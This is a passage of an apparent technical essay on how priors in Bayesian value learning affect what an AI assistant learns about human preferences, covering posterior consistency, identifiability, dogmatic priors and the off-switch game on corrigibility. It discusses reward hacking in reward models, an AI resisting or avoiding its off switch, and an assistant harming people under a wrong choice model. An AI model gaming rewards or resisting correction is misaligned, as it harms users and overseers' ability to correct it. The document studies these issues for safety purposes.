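A designer may expect most features not to matter to a given person. A *spike-and-slab* prior expresses this by setting each weight to exactly zero with probability 1 − π and drawing it from a Gaussian otherwise. The prior still has full support over the weights, because with probability π^d all d of them are drawn from the Gaussian and can take any value. It also gives positive probability to a weight of exactly zero, which no density can do, so the learner can conclude that a feature is irrelevant rather than just unimportant.

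The learner's extra log loss from not knowing in advance which weights are non-zero is larger for people who care about many things. With 29 features, as in the radiology summaries that Shen and colleagues studied, and π = 0.1, this loss is at most 14 nats if five weights are non-zero and 67 nats if all of them are. A hard limit on the number of non-zero weights is much worse. If the designer allows at most five, the prior's support is a collection of five-dimensional slices through a 29-dimensional space. These slices have no volume and contain no open region, so the prior fails both versions of the condition.

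Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, use sparsity to stop a reward model from relying on superficial cues such as the length of an answer. The reward is a sum of learned factors multiplied by weights, and Gamma priors keep both non-negative. With fixed features, non-negative weights would exclude anyone who wants less of a feature. The restriction is milder with learned factors. If a feature f lies between 0 and 1, then −f equals (1 − f) − 1, and the constant cancels when people compare two options. A positive weight on 1 − f therefore expresses the same taste as a negative weight on f. The room designer could do this by listing noise as a feature alongside quiet. A trained network, though, has a complementary factor only if the training data led it to form one.

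### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite list of points are jointly normal. Its *kernel*, k(x, y), is the covariance between the values at x and y. The kernel's *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* consists of all weighted sums of curves k(·, t), each with t held fixed, together with certain limits of these sums. The support of a Gaussian process with mean zero is the closure of this space, as *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces of Gaussian priors* (2008) sets out.

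Ghosal and Roy (2006), in *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression*, prove the half of this result that a designer needs, which is that the process gives positive probability to every ball around every function in the space. They write the random function as an infinite sum of fixed curves, each multiplied by an independent normal number, and write the target function as a sum of the same curves. For large N, the target's terms after the Nth add up to a function that is small everywhere, and with probability close to one, so do the random function's. The first N random coefficients land near the target's with positive probability, because a normal density is never zero. Since those coefficients are independent of the later ones, both events happen together with positive probability, and the random function is then close to the target everywhere.

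A kernel is *universal* if its space can approximate every continuous function to any precision, and a Gaussian process with a universal kernel has full support over the continuous functions. According to *A Kernel-Based Approach for Modelling Gaussian Processes with Functional Information* (2022), the standard squared-exponential and Matérn kernels are universal. The kernel k(x, y) = xy is not universal because it produces only straight lines through the origin. With that kernel, the heating assistant would have its original problem again.

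A designer can also lose universality by adding together kernels that are each universal for only one feature. Suppose a room has scores for quiet, q, and darkness, d, each from 0 to 1. If the kernel is a universal kernel for quiet plus another for darkness, every candidate utility function is a function of q plus a function of d. A guest who values quiet only in a dark room might have the utility q × d. The closest such sum is (q + d)/2 − 1/4, which is off by 1/4 whenever q and d are each 0 or 1.

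A universal kernel can still be a poor choice. The squared-exponential kernel, also called the Gaussian kernel, is universal, but Karvonen and Oates (2026), in *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel*, argue that nobody should use it by default. Its random functions are so smooth that their values in any small neighbourhood determine them everywhere. In one example, all the observations lie in one corner of a square. With this kernel, the remaining uncertainty is almost zero well outside that corner, while with Matérn kernels it rises quickly with distance from the data. The calculations are also unstable, so software often adds artificial noise to the model. For 21 evenly spaced points, numerical errors can grow by a factor of more than 10^24. Karvonen and Oates suggest a Matérn kernel of order 3/2 or 5/2 as the default, which produces rougher functions.

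This is a serious fault in a value learner. An assistant with the Gaussian kernel could watch a guest choose among cheap hotels and become nearly certain of that guest's tastes in expensive ones. The example assumes exact observations of the function, and choices are much noisier, so the false certainty would take longer to develop. I would still follow the advice to use a Matérn prior, since it is also universal and takes no extra work.

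### Neural networks and programs

A finite neural network can express only some functions. A common type of unit outputs zero below a threshold and rises linearly above it. With one input and one layer of m such units, the network's output consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces joined end to end, so its largest error in approximating −x² on [−1, 1] is at least 1/(2(m + 1)²). This bound is 1/2 with no units and 0.005 with nine. A prior on the weights of a network of fixed width therefore fails the condition, even if the error for a simple utility function soon becomes too small to matter as the width grows. A prior that also gives positive probability to every width meets the condition, because wide enough networks can approximate any continuous function.

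Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a one-layer network with suitably scaled random weights converges to a Gaussian process as its width goes to infinity. The kernel depends on the type of unit. It is universal for the units described above, but units that compute a polynomial can produce only polynomials of limited degree.

The reward models that developers use to train language models are so large that a prior over all their weights is hard to handle. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes Bayesian reward models that learn a distribution over the weights instead of a single estimate. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) reviews a method that needs less computation, which freezes the main network and puts a Gaussian approximation over the weights of small add-on adapters. By the closure result, the uncertainty covers only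 reward functions that the adapters can produce from that frozen network.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that report an upper and a lower bound on each reward, by how accurate and well calibrated their predictions are. Both criteria are sensible, but meeting them doesn't establish that the true reward function is in the support. For example, the heating assistant that sees only choices between 0 and 1 predicts them with perfect calibration but still sets the room to the coldest temperature.

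The broadest family consists of computer programs. A *simplicity prior* gives each program that computes a utility function a probability that halves with every extra bit of length. Only countably many functions get positive probability, but they include all polynomials with rational coefficients. These polynomials come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on an interval, so the prior has full support on the space of continuous functions on that interval.

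Nobody can use this prior exactly, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will finish on every input. A designer who considers only programs up to some length is back to a finite list. Complicated tastes also start with much lower prior probability. A utility function whose program is 100 bits longer than its rival's starts 69 nats behind, and at the room assistant's rate of 0.111 nats per choice it would need about 625 choices to catch up. Programs can also output enormous utilities, so the prior needs a bound on utility to avoid the divergent sums described earlier.

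### Adding a broad component

Designers want structured priors because they make learning faster. In *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning*, Goyal and Póczos (2026) quantify how much the right structure can speed up learning. They show that when a learner estimates an unknown probability distribution from n samples, and the prior concentrates on well-separated clusters of distributions, the expected error shrinks roughly as √(k/n), where k is smaller for more concentrated priors. Theories that assume only smoothness predict much slower improvement. In one of their examples, a tenfold improvement would take more than 10^11 times as many samples. But Goyal and Póczos assume that the learner knows the true prior, which a designer of a value learner can't assume.

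A mixture keeps most of the benefit without relying on the structure being right:

prior = (1 − w) × structured prior + w × broad prior, with 0 < w < 1.

If the broad prior has full support, so does the mixture. For any non-empty open set U, the mixture's probability of U is at least w times the broad prior's probability of U, and both w and that probability are positive. The same argument works for the volume version. The structured prior can be as narrow as the designer likes, and can even put all its probability on a single utility function.

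The broad component has to range over functions, not just slopes. If the designer of the heating assistant mixes a narrow Gaussian on the slope with a wide one, every candidate is still a straight line. Mixing 99 per cent lines with 1 per cent of a Matérn Gaussian process solves the problem. If the person's choices alternate between two pairs of options, 0 or 1 and 0 or −1, a true function that had the whole 1 per cent would become more probable than the best line after about 41 choices, as in the room example. The process spreads its 1 per cent over many curves, so the shift away from lines takes longer, but it still happens.

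Another repair is to add functions instead of mixing distributions, so that each candidate is a random line plus an independent random curve from a Matérn process. This prior also has full support, because whatever the line is, the curve has a positive probability of being close to the difference between the line and the true utility function. It suits a person whose utility function is nearly linear but slightly curved. The random curve then has to fit only the small departure from the line, whereas in a mixture the broad component would have to fit the whole function.

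A program that samples candidates from the whole mixture will draw few from the broad component and can miss regions. The designer should therefore sample the two components separately, drawing as many candidates as each requires, and then apply the weights 1 − w and w.

### Asking a language model for the structured part

A designer with no data on earlier users can ask a language model what users probably want. Arcanjo and colleagues do this for seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. A language model can't interpret a utility weight of 0.7, so they ask for quantities in familiar units, such as how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into weights, use these as the means of a Gaussian prior with a fixed standard deviation of 1, and update the prior on the person's choices by Bayes' rule.

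Before any choices were observed, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than a Gaussian centred on zero. Arcanjo and colleagues also compared it with priors fitted to surveys of real users. On log loss, it performed about as well as a prior fitted to a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. On accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer. Most of its benefit came from the model's information about the task, and details of the individual user added little.

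The language model gave a useful centre for the prior but not a useful width. When the researchers asked it for plausible ranges, they had to widen them about sixteenfold before the learner learned as fast as it did with the fixed width. Using the spread of eight repeated answers also made the prior too narrow. These priors were still Gaussian, so they had full support over the weights. But if a Gaussian is sixteen times too narrow, a person whose weights lie one proper standard deviation from the centre has a density e^(−128) times the peak, a handicap of 128 nats. A designer who takes a prior from a language model should set its width independently.

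The utility function in this method is also linear in attributes such as travel time, so it can't represent a commuter who prefers a twenty-minute ride to both shorter and longer ones, regardless of the language model's answers. The method would make a good structured component of a prior if the designer also adds a broad component.

### When two sources of evidence conflict

Support also matters when a designer builds a distribution from several sources. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) gave an early explicit statement of this requirement in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*. In the opening example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from what she says assigns high probability to her preferring toast, and one that learns from her choices assigns high probability to her preferring cake. At least one relies on a wrong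 model of Alice. If the agent multiplies the two likelihoods, which is correct under Bayes' rule when both models are right, every reward function fits one source badly and the result is likely to be useless.

They want a distribution that retreats to uncertainty. One requirement is that its support include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, since each source may have got some weights wrong independently. Another is that the support include intermediate trade-offs. Suppose Alice can fly for $1 in nine hours, $2 in five, $6 in two or $9 in one. One source puts nine times as much weight on time as on money, which favours the one-hour flight, and the other does the reverse, which favours the $1 flight. Equal weights favour the $2 flight, and putting twice as much weight on time as on money favours the $6 flight. The agent should keep all four possibilities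 open and ask Alice.

These requirements are weaker than full support, because they cover only reward functions that combine or lie between the two inputs. Another requirement limits how widely the distribution spreads. If both sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should lead to it as well, or the agent will learn nothing useful from their agreement. The two sources' behaviours should also be about equally likely.

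Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, infers reward functions from behaviour. It simulates one agent for each input reward, mixes their trajectories in a random proportion, and finds a single reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution over reward functions. They prove that following any reward function in the distribution yields at least as much true reward as following the worse of the two inputs. The method meets the requirements on agreement and balance, but neither requirement on support. A variant that starts from all the recombinations of weights meets both support requirements, but only a weak form of the agreement requirement. None of the seven methods they compared met every requirement in its strongest form.

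They tested the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where an agent can turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast. None of these steps can be reversed, and the agent avoids actions that would destroy too much value under its distribution over rewards. Both input reward functions gave pasta a weight of 1. One gave cake 3 and toast 0, and the other gave cake 0 and toast 3. If both 3s are mistakes, pasta is best and the agent should save the flour. Only the methods whose support included a reward function with weights of 1 for pasta and 0 for both cake and toast did so. But if the inputs are right that Alice wants cake or toast, the agent should make dough, and the other methods did better in that case.

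The most instructive failure came from a Gaussian centred between the inputs, the only one of the seven methods with full support over the weights. When both sources favoured cake, with weights of 1 and about 0.1, it was the only method that did not make the cake. With the chosen variance, it assigned a probability of about 22 per cent to the weight on cake being negative.

The damage comes from how much probability the method gives to disliking cake, not from full support itself. If the prior were a mixture with 1 per cent weight on the Gaussian and 99 per cent on a distribution that respects the sources' agreement, that probability would fall to about 0.2 per cent, and the prior would still have full support. The mixture would lose the guarantee about the worse of the two inputs, because the Gaussian part contains reward functions that neither source suggests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues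 did not test such a mixture, but they did ask for a softer version of their requirement on agreement, because the strict version confines the distribution to part of the space of weights. They would prefer support on the whole space when the agent can ask questions.

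## Checking that evidence can lead the prior to the truth

A mixture with a broad component gives every region of tastes some probability, so the assistant can learn about a guest whose tastes the designer did not foresee. That may not be enough for it to learn the truth. Statisticians call a posterior *consistent* at a true parameter θ* if, as observations accumulate, the posterior probability of every open region around θ* tends to one. Consistency requires θ* to be in the prior's support, since updating cannot raise a region's probability from zero. In simple cases, this condition is also sufficient.

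### Repeated choices with finitely many outcomes

Joseph Doob proved the first general theorem on posterior consistency in 1949. It requires that different parameter values give different distributions of data, along with some technical conditions that practical models usually meet. The posterior is then consistent at every parameter value outside some set with prior probability zero.

For the room designer's prior on [0, 2], Doob's theorem guarantees convergence for almost every θ in that range. The guest with θ = −1 lies outside it, where the prior assigns zero probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out the assistant failing that guest forever. Even under the volume version of full support, the theorem doesn't identify which values are exceptions.

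David Freedman proved a more specific result in 1963. If the observations are independent draws from one distribution with finitely many possible outcomes, the posterior is consistent at the true distribution exactly when that distribution lies in the prior's support. A guest's repeated choices between two equally priced rooms meet these conditions, and each value of θ gives a different probability of choosing the quieter room. An assistant with full support on [−2, 2] will therefore converge on θ = −1. The prior that gives positive probability only to rational numbers will also converge on the right answer for a guest with an irrational θ, although Doob's theorem does not guarantee this.

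### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 also covers observations with infinitely many possible outcomes. It has two conditions:

1. For every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of candidates whose KL divergence from the truth is below ε.
2. For every region around the truth, there is a test that reads the record and decides between the truth and the candidates outside the region, with error probabilities that tend to zero as the record grows.

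If both hold and the observations are independent draws from the true distribution, the posterior probability of each such region tends to one.

The proof divides every candidate's likelihood by the likelihood of the truth. The posterior probability of the candidates outside the region is then the prior-weighted total of these ratios over the outside candidates, divided by the same total over all candidates. If a candidate has divergence below ε, its log-likelihood falls behind the truth's by less than ε nats per observation on average. Since such candidates have positive prior probability, the total over all candidates eventually stays above e^(−2εn). Schwartz shows that if suitable tests exist, some have error probabilities that shrink exponentially, so the total over the outside candidates shrinks at some rate e^(−cn). When ε is chosen below c/2, the posterior probability of the outside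 candidates tends to zero.

For the room assistant, a test can count how often the guest takes the quieter room. The guest with θ = −1 takes it 26.9 per cent of the time, and a guest with θ = −0.5 takes it 37.8 per cent of the time. With a cutoff of 32 per cent, the probability of mistaking either guest for the other is below 3 in 10,000 after 1,000 choices (own arithmetic, as are the figures below unless a source is named).

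### How full support can fail

The KL condition is stronger than full support when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose a guest orders from an endless menu and picks item n with probability 1/2ⁿ. Call this true pattern T. The designer also considers a wrong pattern W, with probabilities 2/3ⁿ, and patterns T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Under T_k, the guest orders only the first k items, with the same relative probabilities as under T.

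The prior gives W probability one half and T probability zero, and divides the other half among the T_k in proportion to e^(−4^k). As k grows, T_k becomes arbitrarily close to T, so every open region around T contains some T_k with positive probability. The prior therefore has full support on the space made up of T, W and all the T_k.

The posterior nevertheless converges to W. After 1,000 orders, the guest has typically ordered something around item 11, which refutes T₁ to T₁₀. The surviving patterns predict the record about 118 nats better than W does, but T₁₁'s prior log-probability is more than four million nats below W's. More data makes the problem worse, because the surviving patterns' predictive advantage grows in proportion to the number of orders, while the prior deficit of the first surviving pattern grows roughly with the square of that number.

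The KL condition detects this fault. Each T_k gives probability zero to something the guest sometimes does, so its divergence from T is infinite. W's divergence from T is 0.118 nats, and no candidate with positive prior probability has a smaller one.

Freedman's 1963 paper gives an example of a prior with full support over all distributions on the positive whole numbers. When the data come from a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, the posterior converges to the geometric distribution with parameter 3/4. In 1965 Freedman showed that, with infinitely many possible outcomes, the combinations of prior and truth that give consistency form a topologically small set. That result treats all conceivable priors equally, which designers don't do when they choose one, but it means that nobody can take consistency for granted.

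The room assistant avoids this failure because, under its logistic choice rule, a candidate close to the true utility function at every outcome also has a small divergence. So if full support is defined by closeness at every outcome, it implies the KL condition, even when the candidates are arbitrary continuous curves. This is another reason to require closeness at every outcome and not just at a finite list of quiet scores. The designer still needs the second condition, which for curves usually means limiting how rough they can be.

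A designer can lose this protection by making the prior even broader. Suppose the guest repeatedly states a price for quiet, and each statement equals θ plus an error. To avoid assuming a shape for the errors, the designer uses a prior that covers all symmetric error distributions. Persi Diaconis and Freedman studied this problem in 1986 using a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions, centred on a curve the designer chooses. When that curve is the Cauchy distribution, some true error distributions make the posterior for θ keep swinging between two wrong values. If no observation repeats, the posterior is roughly the one the designer would get by assuming Cauchy errors. The broad prior then behaves like a narrow, misspecified one, and the swings resemble those of the assistant that had to choose between −1 and 1 for an indifferent guest.

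### A consistency theorem for reward functions

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, apply Schwartz's theorem to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour. They describe their result as the first guarantee of its kind for that field. Their method is suited to tasks with few demonstrations but plentiful records of related tasks. For example, a new clinician may have treated few patients, but older notes record what other clinicians did and what they were aiming for. The method estimates the likelihood from the related tasks, treating a state and action as probable under a reward function R if similar states and actions occurred in tasks whose known reward functions resembled R.

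The theorem assumes that the possible reward functions form a closed and bounded set in a finite-dimensional parameter space, and that the prior meets the KL condition at the true reward function R*. Under these assumptions, the posterior probability of reward functions that predict nearly the same behaviour as R* tends to one as the records of both the old tasks and the new one grow without limit.

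The theorem shows only that the posterior gathers around the set of reward functions that predict the same behaviour as R*, which may include some very different ones. It also gives no rate of convergence. Its proof first lets the older records grow until the estimated likelihood is exact, and then applies Schwartz's theorem. With finitely many older records, the estimated likelihood is slightly wrong, and the posterior may settle on whichever reward function best fits it.

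The KL condition also concerns one particular R*, which the designer doesn't know, so to be safe the prior has to meet it at every reward function a person might have. In their smaller experiments, Mandyam and colleagues give the reward in each square of a grid a uniform prior from 0 to 1. This suits the test case, where the true rewards are all 0 or 1, but the reward function of a person who wanted to avoid a square would be outside the support. On a grid of 25 squares, the posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the target corner but gave wrong values to some other squares.

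Schwartz's theorem assumes independent observations, but a person's circumstances usually persist from one choice to the next. Milz, Shapiro and Zhou (2026), in *Stochastic Optimal Control with Side Information and Bayesian Learning*, prove consistency for data whose context follows a Markov chain, so the next context depends only on the current one. They study problems such as stocking a warehouse under uncertain demand, but the mathematics would also fit a guest who alternates between work trips and holidays. The parameter set must be convex, closed and bounded, and the prior density must stay above some positive number throughout it. This condition on the prior is stricter than full support, since the density |θ|/4 has full support but falls to zero at θ = 0.

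Under these and some milder conditions, the posterior concentrates on the set of parameters with the smallest average divergence, which is a single point only if no two parameters tie for the minimum. The chain must also keep returning to every context, so that the learner keeps seeing holidays. The theorem assumes that the learner's decisions don't affect the data. A booking assistant that decides which rooms the guest sees would violate this assumption.

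### Utility functions that predict the same choices

No condition on the support helps when two utility functions predict the same choices. Suppose p(x | θ₁) = p(x | θ₂) for every record x the learner could see. Bayes' rule then gives

Π(θ₁ | x) / Π(θ₂ | x) = [p(x | θ₁) Π(θ₁)] / [p(x | θ₂) Π(θ₂)] = Π(θ₁) / Π(θ₂).

The ratio of the two probabilities never changes.

Suppose that in every hotel the guest has used, the quieter rooms are on higher floors, with one unit of quiet for each unit of height. In one candidate utility function, quiet has a value of 1 and height has a value of 0, and in another these values are swapped. Both predict that the guest will take the quiet, high room over an equally priced noisy, low one 73 per cent of the time. If the first candidate starts with nine times the probability of the second, it still has nine times the probability after 10,000 choices.

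Then the guest travels to a city where the quiet rooms are in the basement. The assistant compares a quiet, low room with a noisy, high one at the same price and expects the quiet room to be better by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units. If the guest cares about height, the booking leaves them one unit worse off. The assistant would have booked the high room if the prior odds had been reversed. Both priors give each candidate positive probability, so both pass any test of support.

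The same thing happens with continuous priors. Suppose quiet has value θ and height has value φ, and the choices eventually reveal only that θ + φ = 1.

| Prior standard deviation of θ | Prior standard deviation of φ | Final estimate of θ | Final standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Both priors are independent normal distributions centred on zero, with full support over the plane. In the second row, the designer expected height to matter little, and the assistant ends up almost certain that the guest values quiet. If the guest cares only about height, the true θ is 0, about ten standard deviations from the estimate. The assistant's conclusion therefore depends on the prior's weights as well as its support, and where the evidence can't distinguish between candidates, it depends only on the weights.

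Different evidence can solve this problem. A choice between a quiet, low room and a noisy, high one changes the odds between the two candidates by a factor of e. If the guest really cares about height, about five such choices would overcome prior odds of nine to one. The designer can check for the problem in advance by comparing pairs of candidates that recommend different bookings to see whether they predict the same choices in the situations the assistant expects to see. If they do, the assistant needs to ask a question or offer a different choice.

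### What behaviour leaves open, and how a wrong choice model misleads

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* works out exactly what behaviour can reveal when a person acts over many steps. It assumes the learner knows the person's policy, which is the exact probability of each action in each state. The table gives its results for three common choice models. The last column lists the errors in the choice model that still let the learner rank all policies correctly.

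| Assumed choice model | What the policy reveals in the same environment | Errors that do no harm |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value | The ranking of all policies | A wrong value of β, the person's reliability |
| The person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly | The ranking of all policies | A wrong weight on the bonus |
| The person takes every optimal action and no others | The optimal policies, but usually not the full ranking | None |

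In the first two rows, the learner still can't identify a unique reward function, but all the reward functions that remain possible rank policies the same way. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the learner acts in the environment where it watched the person.

It stops being harmless when the environment changes. Suppose a hotel honours a request for a quiet room half the time and otherwise assigns a noisy one. A guest who values quiet at 1 and noise at −1 has an expected value of zero from making a request, and so does a guest with the opposite values, so their requests can't show which guest is which. If another hotel honours 51 per cent of requests, only the first guest should make one. The paper proves a general result for the models above, using its scale from 0 to 1 for the distance between reward functions. If the probabilities of what follows an action change at all, every set of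 reward functions that were indistinguishable in the original environment contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to it.

These distances can be a poor guide to the size of the loss. With values of 1 and −1, a change of one percentage point makes a request worth only 0.02, but with values of 1,000 and −1,000 the same request is worth 20. The original behaviour doesn't reveal the size of the values either. The paper also shows that a rule for picking one reward function from each indistinguishable set doesn't remove the problem. A prior can make one member of a set much less probable than another, but only because the designer chose this beforehand.

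A wrong assumption about the environment or the person has similar effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that a learner with a slightly wrong discount rate, the rate at which the person values later rewards less, can infer a badly wrong reward function. Suppose a guest values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 of the same reward today. Losing 9 units of reward today to gain 10 tomorrow then has a net value of zero, so the guest would behave the same way if neither amount mattered to them, or if the 9 were a gain and the 10 a loss. An analyst who assumes 0.91 would value the original trade at 0.1 and the reversed one at −0.1, and so would see them as opposite preferences. Estimates of human discount rates vary by much more than 0.01.

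A wrong β, as in the table's first row, is safe only if the scale of the reward is left free. The room example fixes the scale by setting the coefficient of price to −1. If the true β is 2 and the assistant assumes 1, then from choices between equally priced rooms it will infer θ = −2 for the guest whose true θ is −1. It will then pay too much to avoid noise. If the designer fixes the scale, the assistant should therefore also learn β, from choices in which price varies.

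A rough model of the person can be enough if the learner only needs the optimal policy. The first model in the table works as long as the person takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often. But many ordinary habits break this condition. Suppose a guest with θ = −0.5 chooses as if the first room listed were worth one extra unit, and the website lists the quieter of two equally priced rooms first 80 per cent of the time. The guest then takes the quieter room 53 per cent of the time. An assistant that ignores the list order will converge on θ = 0.14, whatever its prior over θ, and book quiet rooms for a guest who dislikes them.

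The designer can add the tendency to choose the first room listed as another unknown. Because the website sometimes lists the noisier room first, the designer can then learn both this tendency and the taste for quiet from the choices. If the website always listed the quieter room first, the designer could learn only the sum of the two, and the split between them would again depend on the prior.

### Goals and irrationality

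Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why an entirely unknown choice model can't be learned together with the utility function without further assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, but a learner observes only the policy.

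For any policy, there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. Even perfect knowledge of what a person does therefore rules out no reward function. The learner also cannot act cautiously enough to be safe. A theorem of Everitt and colleagues shows that whatever policy the learner follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

Results like this usually disappear once the learner favours simple explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and they find that the shortest explanations include useless ones:

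- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces what they do.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and fails every time.

These take barely more bits to describe than the policy itself. Any sensible explanation also has a mirror image, in which the person has the opposite goals and the opposite planner, and which takes only a few more bits to describe. If it takes ten more, a simplicity prior gives the mirror image 1/1,024 of the sensible explanation's probability. Both predict every action equally well, so observing more actions never changes that ratio.

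The useless explanations would do more damage if they were much shorter than the sensible one. At a difference of 100 bits, the odds against the sensible explanation would be about 10^30 to one, and no observation would change them. Mindermann and Armstrong argue, but do not prove, that such a gap exists because human bias is so detailed. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of each such effect and settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. The argument also depends on the programming language, since a language designed for the purpose could describe the sensible explanation very briefly.

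A simplicity prior can have full support, so full support does little good in this case. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are claims about what people want or how they err that observation alone can't establish. The room assistant already has one, because its designer assumed that every guest would rather pay less. If a guest's reliability β could be negative and prices were equal, a guest who likes noise and chooses well would look the same as a guest who likes quiet and chooses badly. When prices differ, the assumption breaks the tie, because a guest who avoids expensive rooms must have a positive β. The assumption is reasonable for hotels, but finding one that works for all of a person's goals would be much harder.

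A discussion post, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, goes further and calls a prior over preferences "of little use", since nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule that links preferences to behaviour. The post is right that the prior isn't enough on its own, but the hotel examples show that the prior's weights can permanently determine the answer. The post also warns that an AI system with a wrong rule might give a person heroin, see them ask for more, and conclude that it had satisfied their preferences. A commenter replies that in an assistance game, one system both infers and acts, and the true reward stays fixed, so the system can't expect to gain by steering its own beliefs. This is correct within the model, but the commenter accepts that a system with a wrong choice model could still try heroin as an experiment and learn the wrong lesson.

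### Dogmatic priors

A learner's own actions can also limit its evidence. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives positive probability to every computable environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. They showed that for any computable policy, some prior of this kind makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a small threshold. They call such priors dogmatic.

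The construction adds environments that behave normally while the agent follows the chosen policy but give zero reward forever once it departs from that policy. If these environments have enough prior probability, departing is never worth the risk. Since the agent never departs, it never sees evidence against them. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so bounding utility doesn't solve the problem.

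Something similar could happen to the room assistant. Suppose a guest always stays in the same hotel and makes every booking through the assistant. Under one candidate, which has probability 0.99, a different hotel would be better by 1 unit per stay for the next 100 stays. Under another, which has probability 0.01, the first night anywhere else would do 20,000 units of harm. The expected value of trying the other hotel is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −101, so the assistant keeps booking the usual one. Because both candidates predict the same reactions to the usual hotel, the probability of the second stays at 1 per cent for ever.

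An agent can escape by exploring. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter showed in 2016 that an agent that regularly draws one environment from its posterior, and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, will on average eventually do almost as well as if it had known the truth. But this agent would at some point test the warning about the other hotel, and if the warning were correct, the test would leave the guest worse off. The assistant can usually learn the same thing at less risk to the guest by asking, if its choice model treats the guest's answer as evidence.

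A designer can look for dogmatism by simulating guests with known tastes and checking whether the posterior converges on those tastes. The simulated assistant has to make its own bookings. If it's given a fixed record that already includes stays in many hotels, it will learn about those hotels easily, and the test won't reveal if it would never have booked them itself.

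## Checking whether the agent will still accept correction

Even with a good prior, the assistant will be wrong about some guests for a while, and during that time the guests have to be able to overrule it. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Supporters of value learning hope that uncertainty about utility will make an agent corrigible without special programming, but whether it does depends partly on the prior.

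### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. A robot is considering an action that would give a person utility U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once for a payoff of U, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. As in any assistance game, the two share every payoff.

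A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)] to the robot, where E stands for the average under the robot's beliefs. Without waiting, the robot can get E[U] by acting or 0 by switching itself off. If the action looks good, so that E[U] is above zero, then

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − E[U] = P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0].

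If the action looks good, the robot would otherwise take it, so waiting changes the outcome only when the action would be harmful, and then it prevents the whole loss. The gain from waiting is therefore the probability of harm multiplied by the average size of the harm. If the action looks bad, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so the gain is the probability that the action helps multiplied by the average benefit.

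Neither product can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot gives positive probability both to the action helping and to the action doing harm. These two results are the paper's main theorem, and they hold even if the robot is almost sure the action is good.

The theorem holds only if the robot treats the person's decision as evidence about U. If the robot believes that the switch goes off at random, as it might in a lightning strike, the expected value of waiting is a weighted average of E[U] and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two.

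### A support condition on one quantity

The condition for a strict gain is only that the robot's distribution over U has some probability on each side of zero. The robot doesn't need to give positive probability to every region of the parameter space, or even to the person's true utility function.

The room designer's prior, spread evenly over values of θ from 0 to 2, shows the difference (this and later figures are my own arithmetic unless a source is named). In the assistant's first booking, one room is a unit quieter than the other and costs half a unit more. Booking the quieter room changes the guest's utility by θ − 0.5, which is negative for a quarter of the designer's prior, and the average loss in that quarter is 0.25. Asking first is therefore worth 0.0625. If asking is free, the assistant proposes the quieter room, and the guest with θ = −1 refuses it and avoids the loss, even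 though the prior gives their taste probability zero.

When the two rooms cost the same, the change in utility is just θ. No candidate in the prior makes the quieter room harmful, so the assistant gains nothing by asking, and the guest may lose a whole unit of utility.

Full support guarantees a strict gain if the parameter space contains one candidate under which the action helps and another under which it harms. Utility varies continuously with θ, so each candidate lies in an open region of similar ones, and full support gives both regions positive probability. If the action isn't harmful under any candidate in the space, full support makes no difference. A designer can check this by listing actions that would do serious damage if they were unwelcome and computing the prior probability that each one harms the person.

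### What asking is worth

Neth develops an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's belief about her utility from the booking is spread evenly over a range. The table gives Russell's range, Neth's more confident version, and a third in which harm is impossible.

| Range of utility | Probability of harm | Average harm | Value of booking outright | Gain from asking |
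|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 0.4 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
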